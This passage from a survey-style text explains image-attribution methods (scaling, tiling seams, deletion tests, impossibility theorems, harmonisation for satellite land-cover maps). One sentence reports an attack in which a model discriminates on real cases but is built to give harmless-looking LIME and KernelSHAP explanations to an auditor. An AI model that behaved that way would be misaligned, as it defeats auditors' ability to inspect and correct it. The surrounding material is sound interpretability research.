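| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 61.1 | 62.4 | 60.2 | 64.3 |
| HaS | 60.6 | 65.4 | 58.1 | 67.9 |
| CutMix | 60.8 | 64.1 | 59.9 | 66.8 |
| ADL | 61.1 | 63.4 | 59.7 | 63.9 |

HaS scores lowest of the four kinds of training under min–max scaling and highest under IVR. Changing the scaling moves its score by almost ten points, whereas the four scores under min–max scaling are within about half a point of each other. An earlier benchmark used only min–max scaling and concluded that the newer training methods barely improved on ordinary training. Kim and colleagues found that this was true on two general collections of photographs but not on the bird photographs.

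The evaluation used the best threshold for each combination, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain these gaps. But IVR did have an advantage, because Kim and colleagues tuned its percentile on separate images for each dataset and network, while they kept the percentile for PaS at 90. The tuned percentile was between 45 and 60 for the bird images, so IVR pushed about half of each map to zero or below. On the OpenImages dataset, every percentile above zero made the results worse, and max scaling scored highest for ordinary training, with 61.4 against 60.6 for IVR.

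The minimum seems to cause most of the problem on the bird images. When Kim and colleagues set the classifier's negative weights to zero, which removes most negative values from the maps, min–max scaling did about as well as max scaling (75.3 against 74.9 for HaS). On OpenImages, the maxima varied far more than the minima even without this change. No scaling method was best everywhere, and Kim and colleagues recommend choosing one based on the dataset and network.

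All four scalings work on one image at a time, so these results don't show that a common absolute scale would be better. It might well be worse for locating birds, because every photograph contains a bird, some birds produce a weaker response than others, and the task is to find the strongest region in each image. A satellite tile, however, may contain no protected land, and then an office shouldn't mark even the strongest region. This fits the result from *Visual-TCAV* that stretching each map separately produced false responses on images without the concept.

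### Seams between tiles

Classifiers often accept only one image size. Stomberg and colleagues' network ends in fully connected layers that need a fixed number of inputs, so a larger scene must be split into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels. The model scores each tile separately, so a forest's attribution can change abruptly at a tile boundary, as in the earlier Alvdal example. A common colour scale doesn't remove this change.

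Scaling each tile separately can create a seam between tiles whose raw values agree. Suppose a forest has a raw value of 0.3 in two neighbouring tiles. This is the highest value in the eastern tile, but the western tile also contains a wetland with 0.9. After each tile is divided by its own maximum, the forest becomes 0.33 in the west and 1 in the east. Scaling can also hide a real difference. If the forest has the highest value in both tiles, 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, it becomes 1 in both and the seam disappears. Readers therefore need the raw values on both sides of the boundary to tell whether the tiles agree.

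Cutting a scene into tiles can also change the activations along the seams. Near the edge of a tile, a convolutional filter reaches beyond the image, and the network usually fills the missing positions with zeros instead of data from the neighbouring land. Overlapping the tiles and discarding their margins reduces this effect.

Tile size also changes the values in the map. In networks that average their feature maps, Grad-CAM divides each value by the number of positions in the grid. A position whose weighted activations sum to 5 gets 5/64, or about 0.08, on an 8 by 8 grid. If the same image is cut into quarters, each with a 4 by 4 grid, the same activations produce 5/16, or about 0.31. The divisor is the same for tiles of equal size, but it differs between tiles of different sizes and between a tile and the whole image.

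An office can test for seams by running the model again with the grid shifted by half a tile. A boundary that moves with the grid comes from the tiling, while one that stays in place is more likely to be a real feature of the landscape. Averaging the maps from the two runs would soften the seams. SESS, a method that PyPI's *grad cam* lists among the library's features, extends this idea by computing maps for sliding windows of several sizes and combining them in a weighted average.

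Averaging overlapping windows smooths the transition between them but doesn't remove its cause. If the forest gets 0.8 in windows to the west and 0.3 in windows to the east, the combined map fades from one value to the other across the overlap. Readers may mistake the fade for a real change in the forest, so it is harder to recognise as an artefact than a straight line through the trees.

### Training tiles to agree with the whole image

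Researchers can also train the model so that its maps depend less on how an image is cut into tiles. *Puzzle-CAM* (Jo and Yu, 2021) divided each training photograph into four quarters, computed a class activation map for each, and joined the four maps. The joined map differed visibly from the map of the whole photograph. Jo and Yu suggest that the quarters' maps highlight too much because each quarter lacks the context of the whole image.

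They therefore trained the network on three losses at once:

total loss = classification loss of the whole image + classification loss of the joined quarters + α · (difference between the two maps)

The difference term sums the absolute differences between the joined map and the whole map. Its weight, α, rose gradually to 4 during the first half of training. The two classification losses matter because two blank maps would also have a difference of zero.

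The table shows how well the maps matched hand-drawn object outlines on photographs from PASCAL VOC. The score is the overlap between the highlighted area and the outlined area, averaged across classes.

| Losses used in training | Overlap |
| --- | --- |
| Whole image only | 47.8% |
| Whole image and joined quarters | 47.7% |
| Whole image and map difference | 49.2% |
| All three | 51.5% |

Classifying the quarters brought no improvement by itself, so the improvement depends on requiring the maps from the quarters to agree with the map from the whole image. However, the overlap score measures how well the maps fit the objects, and Jo and Yu don't report how much the quarter and whole-image maps still differed. The final maps also came from whole photographs, so the scores don't show how the model would perform on a scene that has to be processed in pieces.

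*Self-supervised Equivariant Attention Mechanism for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2020) applied a similar idea to changes such as resizing. Enlarging an image should enlarge its map in the same way and change nothing else. Ordinary class activation maps don't meet this condition, so the method adds it to training. This could help with satellite images of different resolutions, but it doesn't address the loss of context where an image is cut into tiles.

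Training a model to give matching maps for an image and its quarters produces a new model. The new maps may be more consistent, but they don't explain the decisions of the model an office already uses. The training can also remove useful differences between maps. If a harbour has ships in one quarter of the image and a quay in another, a model that needs both to recognise it should give different maps for the quarters and the whole. Training against that difference pushes the model towards classifying ships and quays separately. This may be acceptable for land cover, since what lies a kilometre away doesn't change whether an area is bog. For classes that depend on how things are arranged, it could make the model worse.

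### Microscope slides with billions of pixels

Pathologists' digital slides are also too large to process whole, but classifiers for them usually combine all the patches of a slide into one decision. The network gives each patch an attention weight, and the heatmap shows these weights. In many such networks, the weights of one slide sum to 1. A weight of 0.0002 is therefore four times the average on a slide with 20,000 patches, but less than half the average on a slide with 2,000. A common absolute scale would be misleading for comparing slides here, because the raw weight depends on how much tissue is on the slide.

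Percentiles within each slide remove the effect of slide size. *Aligning Cellular Sheaves with Classifier Attention for Interpretable Weakly-Supervised Pathology Localization* (2026) uses them to train a component meant to mark boundaries between regions. It ranks the differences in attention between connected patches within each slide, then counts the smallest 30% as agreement and the largest 30% as disagreement. Because every slide has a largest 30%, the training treats that share of connections as boundaries even on a slide of uniform healthy tissue, where all the differences are tiny.

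A simple alternative is to multiply each weight by the number of patches, so that 1 means average attention on every slide. The uniform slide would then look nearly flat, as it should. But a slide filled with tumour could look just as flat, because no patch would stand out from the average.

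## Whether any map can be shown to be the right one

When two attribution methods disagree, one of the maps may be wrong, or both may be right because the methods measure different things. A conservation office should discard a wrong map, but if both maps are right, it has to decide which of those things it wanted to measure.

### Maps that are wrong for any question

Some errors don't depend on the question. On the grids of disconnected photographs, Grad-CAM credits a photograph that cannot affect the target score. Sarpong and Commey describe another test, which replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. A map that reflects what the network learned should then change substantially. The maps did not do so for Deconvolution or for guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Passing this test is only a minimum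 requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

How to judge a map is less clear when someone has built the model to deceive an auditor. Sarpong and Commey report an attack in which a model discriminates on real cases but gets harmless-looking explanations from LIME and KernelSHAP. Both methods test the model on unrealistic inputs, where the attacker makes it behave differently. The explanations correctly describe the model's behaviour on those inputs, but not on the real cases the auditor wanted to know about.

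### Methods as approximations over different neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) makes the best case that methods measure different things. It shows that eight methods all replace the model with a linear one that approximates it over some neighbourhood, meaning a set of altered inputs. The gradient uses copies of the image with a tiny amount of noise, Integrated Gradients uses dimmed copies, and LIME and KernelSHAP use copies with some features set to zero. In the gradient-based methods, the linear model is fitted to the original model's slopes, while in LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion it is fitted to the original model's scores.

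In the earlier example a·b², with both pixels at 1, the gradient assigns 1 to a and 2 to b. It predicts that brightening b by 1% raises the score by 0.02, which is almost exactly right. But it predicts that turning both pixels black lowers the score by 3, when the score actually falls by 1. Integrated Gradients assigns 1/3 to a and 2/3 to b, so it correctly predicts the effect of turning both pixels black but predicts only a third of the effect of brightening b.

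Han and colleagues prove that if a linear explanation of a model is accurate over one neighbourhood of inputs, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least d. Here d is the largest error, over all possible inputs, of the best linear approximation to the model. If the model is itself linear, d is zero and one explanation can be accurate everywhere. For any other model d is above zero, so it makes little sense to ask for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

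They also tested this on a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. For each method, they altered the features it ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, which should be very little. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

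This account doesn't cover Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation or Deconvolution, so it can't justify their maps. Han and colleagues also recommend choosing a method that recovers the weights of a linear model, which for continuous data favours the gradient and SmoothGrad. But that criterion fits only a particular kind of question. In the earlier investment example, it would suit someone deciding where to put an extra dollar, but not someone asking where the existing money came from.

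### What the impossibility theorem proves

Even if a map correctly answers the question its formula defines, people may use it to answer another. For example, they may read a positive attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing under four conditions:

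- The method is complete, measured against the average baseline score if there are several baselines.
- The method is linear. If the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.
- The baseline lies, at least sometimes, outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the image with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

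Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. Suppose someone uses such a map to decide whether the score rises or falls as a feature increases. Let sensitivity be the probability of recognising a falling score that their rule can guarantee for every model in the class, and let specificity be the same guarantee for a rising score. The theorem states that, whatever the rule:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

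A rule that always identifies at least 90% of falling scores therefore cannot guarantee identifying more than 10% of rising ones, whereas a coin toss guarantees 50% for both.

Three models that each take a single pixel as input are enough to show why. The pixel has brightness 0.6, the baseline is black, and the user asks about changes of up to 0.1. Each model's score is linear between the listed points.

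| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Score at 0.7 | Attribution | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

With one pixel, completeness requires the attribution to equal the image's score minus the baseline's score. A and B therefore get the same attribution, although brightening the pixel raises one score and lowers the other. A and C behave identically near the image but get different attributions. The gradient gives the right direction for all three, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably shows whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes.

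The proof for larger images uses models that depend on only one of the pixels. Linearity then reduces the problem to the single-pixel case.

Later summaries sometimes claim more than the theorem proves. Sarpong and Commey write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once, so disagreement is mathematically unavoidable. Elsewhere they include "a faithfulness-style criterion" among the properties, which is closer to the theorem, but their conclusion about disagreement still doesn't follow. On the models in the proof, every complete and linear method returns the same number, so the theorem would hold even if all these methods always agreed. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as occlusion and Grad-CAM.

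Two other impossibility results are easy to confuse with this one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Its proof starts from equally good models that rank features differently, so it concerns differences between models, not methods. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for some very simple functions if a single group of features is correlated, but that attributions to groups of features can succeed. The success of group attributions is encouraging for satellite images, where neighbouring pixels are correlated and people mostly care about whole regions.

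### How often the inference fails in practice

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in a rich class, and attribution may be more reliable on trained networks. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) likewise finds that common explanations reveal nothing about an arbitrary model but become informative if the model is known to be simple or robust.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average cases. For a simple family of curved models with one input, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction for between a quarter and half of the models. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which contain small images of digits, clothing, or animals and vehicles. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions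 showed which way the score moved and whether it moved unusually far.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but on images every method was close to guessing. The experiments changed single pixels, so the image result is weaker evidence about whole wetlands or roads, although the theorem extends to groups of features.

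Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering such questions by running the model repeatedly. Suppose the score changes by at most L when a feature changes by 1, and the user wants to detect any effect of at least ε within a change of δ. With n random test values, the probability of detecting the effect is at least:

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and ten features that can vary independently require about 20,000 runs for 90%. An office that wants to know what happens if bare soil replaces one wetland needs only one extra run, because it has specified the change completely.

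### Deletion, insertion and retraining

Researchers usually want to score a whole map instead of checking one change. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution.
2. Replace the highest-ranked ones with a chosen value and record the target score.
3. Replace the next ones as well, and continue.
4. Average the recorded scores.

A low average means the score fell early, which counts as evidence that the map is faithful. If the scores after four steps are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.175. A map that produces 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 averages 0.45 and looks worse. Deletion can also start with the lowest-ranked pixels, in which case the score should stay high for as long as possible.

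The insertion test starts with a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map makes the score rise quickly. Gevaert and colleagues point out that inserting the top pixels gives the same image as deleting all the others. Insertion is therefore the lowest-first deletion test run backwards, if both use the same replacement value.

These tests have the same problem as occlusion, because something has to replace the deleted pixels. The flood study's deletion curves showed how much the choice of replacement matters. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* gives an example in which a black patch over part of the fields in an aerial image of farmland raised the model's probability for agricultural land from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the image black, the probability was still 0.38. Black is an even stranger choice in a thermal band, where a value of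 zero has no physical meaning. Gevaert and colleagues reduce the problem by deleting at most 15% of the pixels, but even the first replacement can mislead a model.

The ROAR (remove and retrain) test is meant to solve this by making the replacements familiar to the model. It deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on the result, and measures how much accuracy falls, then repeats this with random pixels for comparison. However, the new model can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. If the original recognised protected land only by its wetlands, and the new one learns to use the forests, accuracy may hardly fall even though the map was right. Gevaert and colleagues therefore argue that ROAR measures which pixels are informative in the data, not which ones the original model used.

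The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. For example, deleting a precisely outlined bird leaves a bird-shaped blank. A later test, ROAD (remove and debias), avoids retraining and fills the gaps with noisy values interpolated from nearby pixels, which makes the outline harder to see. But these replacement values may also affect the prediction.

### Rankings that change with the test

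If these tests measured the same property, they should rank attribution methods similarly. Duan, Li and colleagues checked this for eight methods in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2024. They used six convolutional networks and four datasets, one of which contained satellite and aerial images. Running both highest-first and lowest-first deletion gave 26 test cases. They called two rankings strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8.

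| What changed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
| --- | --- |
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of deletion | 0 of 9 |

ROAD did no better, with no strong correlations between any of the four cases tested. But 0.8 is a demanding threshold for eight methods. If the best method falls to fifth place and the next four each move up one, the correlation drops to 0.76. Unrelated rankings would exceed 0.8 only about 1% of the time, so the results show that rankings are unstable, not that they are random. The rankings also changed little between stages of training the same network, which suggests that most of the differences between cases are real.

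Duan and colleagues combined all 26 rankings into one score per method, based on the odds that one method beats another. Gradient times input came first with 2.32 and Integrated Gradients second with 2.07, which means that Gradient times input beats Integrated Gradients in only about 56% of cases. Deconvolution came last with −3.97, so the combined ranking is more useful for identifying a poor method than for choosing between good ones.

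*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) found similar instability on satellite and aerial scenes. It compared five attribution methods on three datasets using ten metrics, two of which measure faithfulness. One correlates the attributions of deleted pixels with the resulting drop in the score, and the other deletes whole segments in order of importance. The table shows the best method for each and its score.

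| Dataset | Deleting pixels | Deleting segments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BigEarthNet (Europe) | Grad-CAM, 0.73 | DeepLIFT, 0.59 |
| DeepGlobe (southern Asia) | Occlusion, 0.75 | Occlusion, 0.68 |
| Five Billion Pixels (China) | Occlusion, 0.81 | Grad-CAM, 0.62 |

On the European images, occlusion ranked last of the five methods when the test deleted segments. The gaps between scores were also small. On DeepGlobe, a random map scored 0.57 in the segment test, and the best method scored 0.68. The study attributes this to redundancy, because deleting part of a large field hardly affects the score while the rest of the field remains.

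It then tested the metrics themselves by adding noise to the images or the network's weights. A reliable metric should give similar results when the noise leaves the predicted class unchanged and different results when the class changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pixel and segment tests scored 0.56 and 0.60. For the segment test on European images, deleting the least relevant segments first and replacing them with average values gave 0.75, while deleting the most relevant ones first and replacing them with black gave 0.61.

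The most reliable metric, with a reliability of 0.79, measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. But a map that never changes would score perfectly on it without explaining anything. The study acknowledges that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid. It also recommends Grad-CAM overall based on averages that include stability and compactness, so the recommendation doesn't establish that Grad-CAM's maps are the most faithful.

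### A test with familiar gaps

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, made deletions familiar to the network without training a separate model for each attribution method. They trained the network a little further on photographs, half of which had one patch missing, chosen at random so that its position couldn't reveal the class. They then divided each test image into 16 patches, deleted one patch at a time, and recorded the drop in the logit. A method's score is the rank correlation between these drops and the sums of its attributions in each patch, averaged over all test images.

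The extra training changed the network only slightly. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.9%, and its probabilities for the correct class shifted by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and another network, VGG-16. The replacement value also mattered much less. When Hesse and colleagues repeated the procedure with random noise or a blurred copy instead of zeros, the rankings of methods correlated with the original ranking at 0.99 and 0.96, respectively.

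Hesse and colleagues compared 23 attribution methods. The best method that works on any network was Integrated Gradients with random uniform baselines, which scored only 0.25 on ResNet-50. BagNet-33, a network that produces its own map by adding up evidence from small pieces of the image, scored 0.797 but was less accurate, at 68.4%. When the team used 64 patches instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06.

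They also found that raw attributions often did better than absolute values, contrary to earlier studies. Suppose one patch contains attributions of +5 and −4 and another contains +3. If the effects simply add up, deleting the first patch lowers the logit by 1 and deleting the second lowers it by 3. The raw sums rank the patches correctly, but the absolute values sum to 9 and 3, which reverses the order.

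The earlier studies used deletion tests that rank all the pixels once and then delete more and more of them. Hesse and colleagues got the same result with that test, but when they recalculated the map after every deletion, the raw values of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. They suggest that signs matter most for small changes to an image and magnitudes for large ones. If so, neither result is wrong, and someone who asks about removing one wetland should keep the signs.

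This test defines the right answer as the effect of deleting one patch, so the low scores don't prove that the maps are mostly wrong. An occlusion map with the same patches and replacement value would score 1 by construction. If two redundant wetlands lie in different patches, the correct value for both under this test is 0, so a method that divides the credit between them can lose points. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore combinations of patches and that there is no single correct way to simplify a model.

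The same problem affects their finding that maps of logits do better than maps of probabilities. Their test measures drops in the logit, so it favours maps that explain the logit.

### A protocol for investigating disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for deciding whether a disagreement is substantive:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output at the same granularity, for example pixels or regions.
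2. Compare their value functions, which define the score when features are absent, and their baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more samples or steps.
4. Call the disagreement substantive only if everything so far matches.

The table applies this to four disagreements from earlier sections.

| Maps compared | Result of the protocol | Cause of the difference |
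| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients for the 2022 climate map, with a baseline of zero or of 1850–1880 | Baselines differ | The maps compare 2022 with different things |
| Integrated Gradients for a·b², with 20 steps or exact | Approximation error | Too few steps |
| Integrated Gradients and Shapley values for a·b² | Substantive | Pixels brighten together or one by one |
| Grad-CAM and LayerCAM on disconnected photographs | Substantive | Grad-CAM averages gradients over all positions |

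The protocol works well for the climate map and the rounding error, and it would prevent many pointless arguments about which method is better. But it leads to the same verdict for the last two rows, although they are very different from each other. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both divide the score correctly by their own rules, whereas Grad-CAM makes an error that only a test with a known answer revealed.

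Elsewhere in their survey, Sarpong and Commey also require the path and the perturbation distribution to match, two more of their five choices. Adding these to the protocol would explain the difference between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, because the two follow different paths. But the more choices have to match, the fewer disagreements can count as substantive, and two methods that match in every respect are usually the same method. Some comparisons can't pass the second step. The plain gradient, for example, has no baseline to compare with the one used for occlusion.

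The protocol also applies only to maps of the same prediction. Two Integrated Gradients maps of different scenes can use the same target logit, pixel size and baseline, and enough steps to make the approximation error negligible. A wetland can still get far less attribution in one scene than in the other because other wetlands there make it redundant.

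## Making attributions consistent across scenes by averaging over similar features

Harmonisation replaces each attribution with the average attribution that similar activations received across the training set. A wetland then gets about the same attribution whether it is the only one in a scene or one of twenty, provided its activations are similar in both cases. Stomberg and colleagues introduced the procedure in their 2023 landscape study because their model's attributions were inconsistent between tiles.

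### The procedure step by step

Harmonisation works best with a layer that represents whole patterns at the full resolution of the image. Stomberg and colleagues built a network with such a layer in the middle. A U-Net takes a tile of 256 by 256 pixels with ten spectral bands and returns an activation map of the same size, with three values between −1 and 1 at each pixel. A much smaller network, called the head, turns this map into a score from 0 for human-influenced land to 1 for protected land. After training both parts together, they took these steps:

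1. Run all 19,123 training images through the U-Net to get their activation maps.
2. Apply an attribution method to the head, so that every pixel of every activation map gets an attribution.
3. Treat the three values at each pixel as a point in activation space. Cut each axis into 20 intervals of width 0.1, which divides the space into 8,000 cells.
4. For each cell, average the attributions within each image, then average these image means.
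5. For a new scene, run only the U-Net, find the cell of each pixel, and give the pixel that cell's average.
6. Colour a pixel grey if its activation lies where training activations are rare, with a density below half the average.

For example, a pixel with the activation (0.52, −0.31, 0.07) belongs to the cell that runs from 0.5 to 0.6, from −0.4 to −0.3 and from 0 to 0.1. If the average attribution in that cell is 0.4, every pixel in it gets an attribution of 0.4 in every scene. The training images contain about 1.25 billion pixels, an average of 157,000 per cell, but the pixels are spread very unevenly across the cells.

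New scenes don't pass through the head, the only part that requires a fixed image size, so the U-Net can process a large scene whole, without tile seams.

The two-stage average in step 4 can give a very different result from averaging all the pixels at once. Suppose one image has 100 similar pixels with an attribution of 0.9, and another has 900 with 0.1. Averaging over all 1,000 pixels gives 0.18, because most of them come from the second image. Averaging within each image first, and then across the two images, gives 0.5. Stomberg and colleagues chose this method so that scenes with a lot of one pattern would not dominate. The drawback is that a few stray pixels in one image count as much as a whole forest in another. If a third image has a single pixel in the cell, with an attribution of −0.6, the two-stage average falls from 0.5 to 0.13, while the pixel average stays at 0.18.

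Stomberg and colleagues kept negative values in Grad-CAM, so each attribution is a weighted sum of the pixel's three activation values. The weights are the same everywhere in a tile but can differ between tiles, and harmonisation in effect replaces each tile's own weights with typical ones. For example, if a forest has the activation (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and the weights are 2, 1 and 0 in one tile and 1, 1 and 0 in the next, its attribution is 0.8 in the first tile and 0.3 in the second. Harmonisation over these two tiles gives it 0.55 in both.

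### Training the network to respond to small areas

A classifier trained only on the labels 0 and 1 tends to give scores close to 0 or 1, so hiding a small area barely changes the score. Stomberg and colleagues avoided this with a version of CutMix. They pasted a strip from one training image onto the edge of another and adjusted the label in proportion. If protected land covers 16% of an otherwise human-influenced image, the target score is 0.16.

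The network learned this task well. Its typical error on mixed test images was about 0.06. On unmixed images, it misclassified only 1 of 1,712 human-influenced tiles and 3 of 692 protected tiles.

CutMix probably also makes harmonisation easier. If the correct score is the share of protected land, the network can do well by adding up small contributions from every part of the image. Strong interactions between distant patterns would mostly reduce its accuracy.

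### Hiding similar features together

A square patch on a shoreline hides water and land at once, so its occlusion result mixes the effects of both. Activation space occlusion instead hides all the pixels of an image whose activations fall into the same cell, wherever they are. Stomberg, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Wilderness Characteristics Using Explainable Machine Learning in Satellite Imagery*, describe the method in detail. They set the activations in a cell to zero, run the head again, and calculate:

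attribution of a cell = average over images of [ (score before − score after) / number of hidden activations ]

For example, if hiding 5,000 activations lowers the score from 0.900 to 0.891, the image contributes 0.009 / 5,000, or 1.8 millionths. The example cells have values of this size, such as 1.8 millionths for one associated with wild land and −2.0 millionths for one associated with human influence. The method skips images with ten or fewer activations in the cell, which limits the influence of stray pixels.

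This method can detect redundancy that ordinary occlusion misses. In the earlier example of twenty redundant wetlands, hiding all of them together lowers the score from 1 to 0, and each wetland gets a twentieth of the drop. But if the wetlands' activations fall into several cells, or a forest could replace them as evidence, the score may still not change.

Zero is a better replacement value here than in an ordinary image because the network was trained with it. In the 2022 study, Stomberg and colleagues set random activations to zero during training, with a probability of 20% to 50%, so that the head would learn to treat zero as neutral. But hiding a pattern whose activation is already close to zero changes little, so its attribution is near zero even if the model depends on it.

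For comparison, they also slid patches of 8 by 8 pixels across the satellite images of Alvdal and replaced the covered pixels with zeros. The resulting maps were much coarser. In the 2020 map, tiles in the middle of the valley also had weaker attributions than tiles at its sides. Sliding the patch in steps of 4 pixels takes almost 4,000 runs of the whole network per tile, while a harmonised map needs one run of the U-Net. Part of the improvement must come from the better replacement value and from averaging over the training set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding similar features together.

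### What the maps of Fennoscandia show

In 2023, Stomberg and colleagues harmonised three methods on images of Norway, Sweden and Finland: Grad-CAM, activation space occlusion, and ordinary occlusion with square patches on the activation map. Before harmonisation, Grad-CAM and activation space occlusion separated positive from negative attributions clearly within the activation space, but ordinary occlusion mixed them in the region between the two. After harmonisation, all three looked similar, although Grad-CAM had stronger positive values, activation space occlusion had stronger negative ones, and the neutral region for ordinary occlusion was in a different place.

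The table shows how common each type of land cover is in the two kinds of image, alongside the harmonised Grad-CAM attributions it received in the test images.

| Land cover | Share of protected land | Share of human-influenced land | Attributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arable land | 0.0% | 26.4% | Almost all negative |
| Inland wetlands | 14.6% | 1.1% | Almost all positive |
| Open land with little vegetation | 16.9% | 0.3% | Almost all positive |
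| Forest | 34.6% | 50.8% | Both |
| Inland water | 3.8% | 5.0% | Around zero |

The attributions mostly follow these shares, which is reassuring but also means that much of the map could come from a simple list of which land cover occurs where. The forests are more informative, because the model distinguishes between kinds of forest. Forests around the Letsi power plant in Sweden got positive attributions, while those in North Ostrobothnia in Finland, where the satellite image shows trees planted in rows, got negative ones.

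Some other results were less accurate:

- Peat production fields in North Ostrobothnia got positive attributions, as if they were protected wetland.
- The model did not distinguish the artificial reservoir at Letsi from a natural lake.
- Some roads had wide negative areas around them, while other roads and most power lines did not appear at all.
- In Alvdal, several small clearings produced negative attributions across the whole fragmented area between them.

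The 2022 study suggests that the model misjudged the peat fields because its training data contained few or none of them. The grey mask could not catch this error because the peat fields evidently had activations that were common in training, unlike the river at Letsi and the cloud shadows that it did hide. The mask can therefore show that a feature is unfamiliar to the model, but not that the model has mistaken it for something familiar. The attribution map may even be correct in showing that the model treats the peat fields as evidence for protection.

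Harmonisation removes differences that arise in the head but not those that arise in the U-Net, so harmonised maps still depend on context. In Alvdal, for example, a clearing can change the activations of the trees around it.

Stomberg and colleagues also repeated the experiment with one change at a time.

| Change | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| 64 cells instead of 8,000 | Similar maps with more abrupt transitions |
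| Two activation channels instead of three | Very similar maps |
| One activation channel | Abstract maps, partly with stripes |
| Labels of 0 and 1 without CutMix | Similar patterns, but positive and negative attributions differ greatly in strength |
| Four spectral bands instead of ten | Similar maps |
| 191 training images instead of 19,123 | Similar maps |
| ResNet-18 as the head | Positive and negative attributions mix much more within the activation space |

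The result for the ResNet-18 head matters most because a deeper head can combine patterns in more complicated ways after the layer where the attributions are computed. Similar activations may then count for protection in one image and against it in another, which makes averaging them much harder to justify. The method's good results in Fennoscandia therefore depend partly on a small head and on training that rewards adding up areas.

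The 2022 study also tested photographs, using one model for bedrooms and dining rooms and another for windmills and lighthouses. The maps were mostly neutral and often highlighted edges, such as the blade of a windmill. The approach seems better suited to land cover, because the model responds to whole areas there.

### The 2025 evaluation

The Fennoscandia study had no pixel-level record of which areas were natural, and it compared only three methods on one dataset. In *Building consistency in explanations*, Stomberg, Reißner and colleagues (2025) tested harmonisation more broadly, using two satellite datasets for land cover classification, three convolutional architectures and nine attribution methods. Harmonisation raised the ordinary correlation between maps from different methods by 0.18 on average. It also improved the micro F1 score, which measures how well the maps match the true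 land cover, by 12%.

An increase of 0.18 is substantial, but its importance depends on the starting point. Nieradzik and colleagues measured an average of 0.17 on wood images, and raising that to 0.35 would still leave agreement weak. An increase from 0.70 to 0.88 would make the maps close to interchangeable for many purposes.

The methods also benefited differently from harmonisation. Grad-CAM's attributions already matched the features well. Harmonisation reduced the heavy noise in other gradient-based methods and increased the resolution of occlusion maps.

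Grad-CAM's attributions match the features well partly because its formula uses the same weights at every position, so two pixels with the same activation always get the same attribution within an image. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* criticises this property because it merges the separate effects of two objects into one set of weights. Attributions can therefore match the features well without being faithful.

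*Improving Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications to Land Cover Mapping* (Stomberg, 2026), a doctoral thesis from April 2026, brings this work together. It names the architecture UH-Net and presents two attribution methods that work on features instead of positions, so they are harmonised to some degree from the start. Activation space occlusion fits this description. The thesis also maps naturalness across Fennoscandia from 2018 to 2024. Harmonisation suits such a series because it gives the same activation the same attribution every year, although a dry summer or a change in image processing could still alter the activations.

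### Agreement that the procedure creates by itself

Harmonisation itself produces some of the increase in correlation, because it makes every map of a scene a function of the same activation map, so all of them share its outlines. Suppose a scene contains only water and forest, each in its own cell. One attribution method gives them 0.10 and 0.50, and another gives them 0.30 and 0.31. The correlation between the two maps is exactly 1, even though the second method's values for water and forest are almost equal. If the second method had given forest 0.29 instead, the correlation would be exactly −1. With more cells, the maps can differ in more ways, but their outlines still match.

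Averaging also raises the correlation by cancelling random differences between pixels. This is a real improvement if the differences were noise, as they probably were for many of the gradient methods.

A useful control would be to harmonise a map unrelated to the model's decisions, such as pixel brightness. If harmonising both maps made brightness agree much better with Grad-CAM, a similar share of the improved agreement between real attribution methods would probably come from harmonisation itself.

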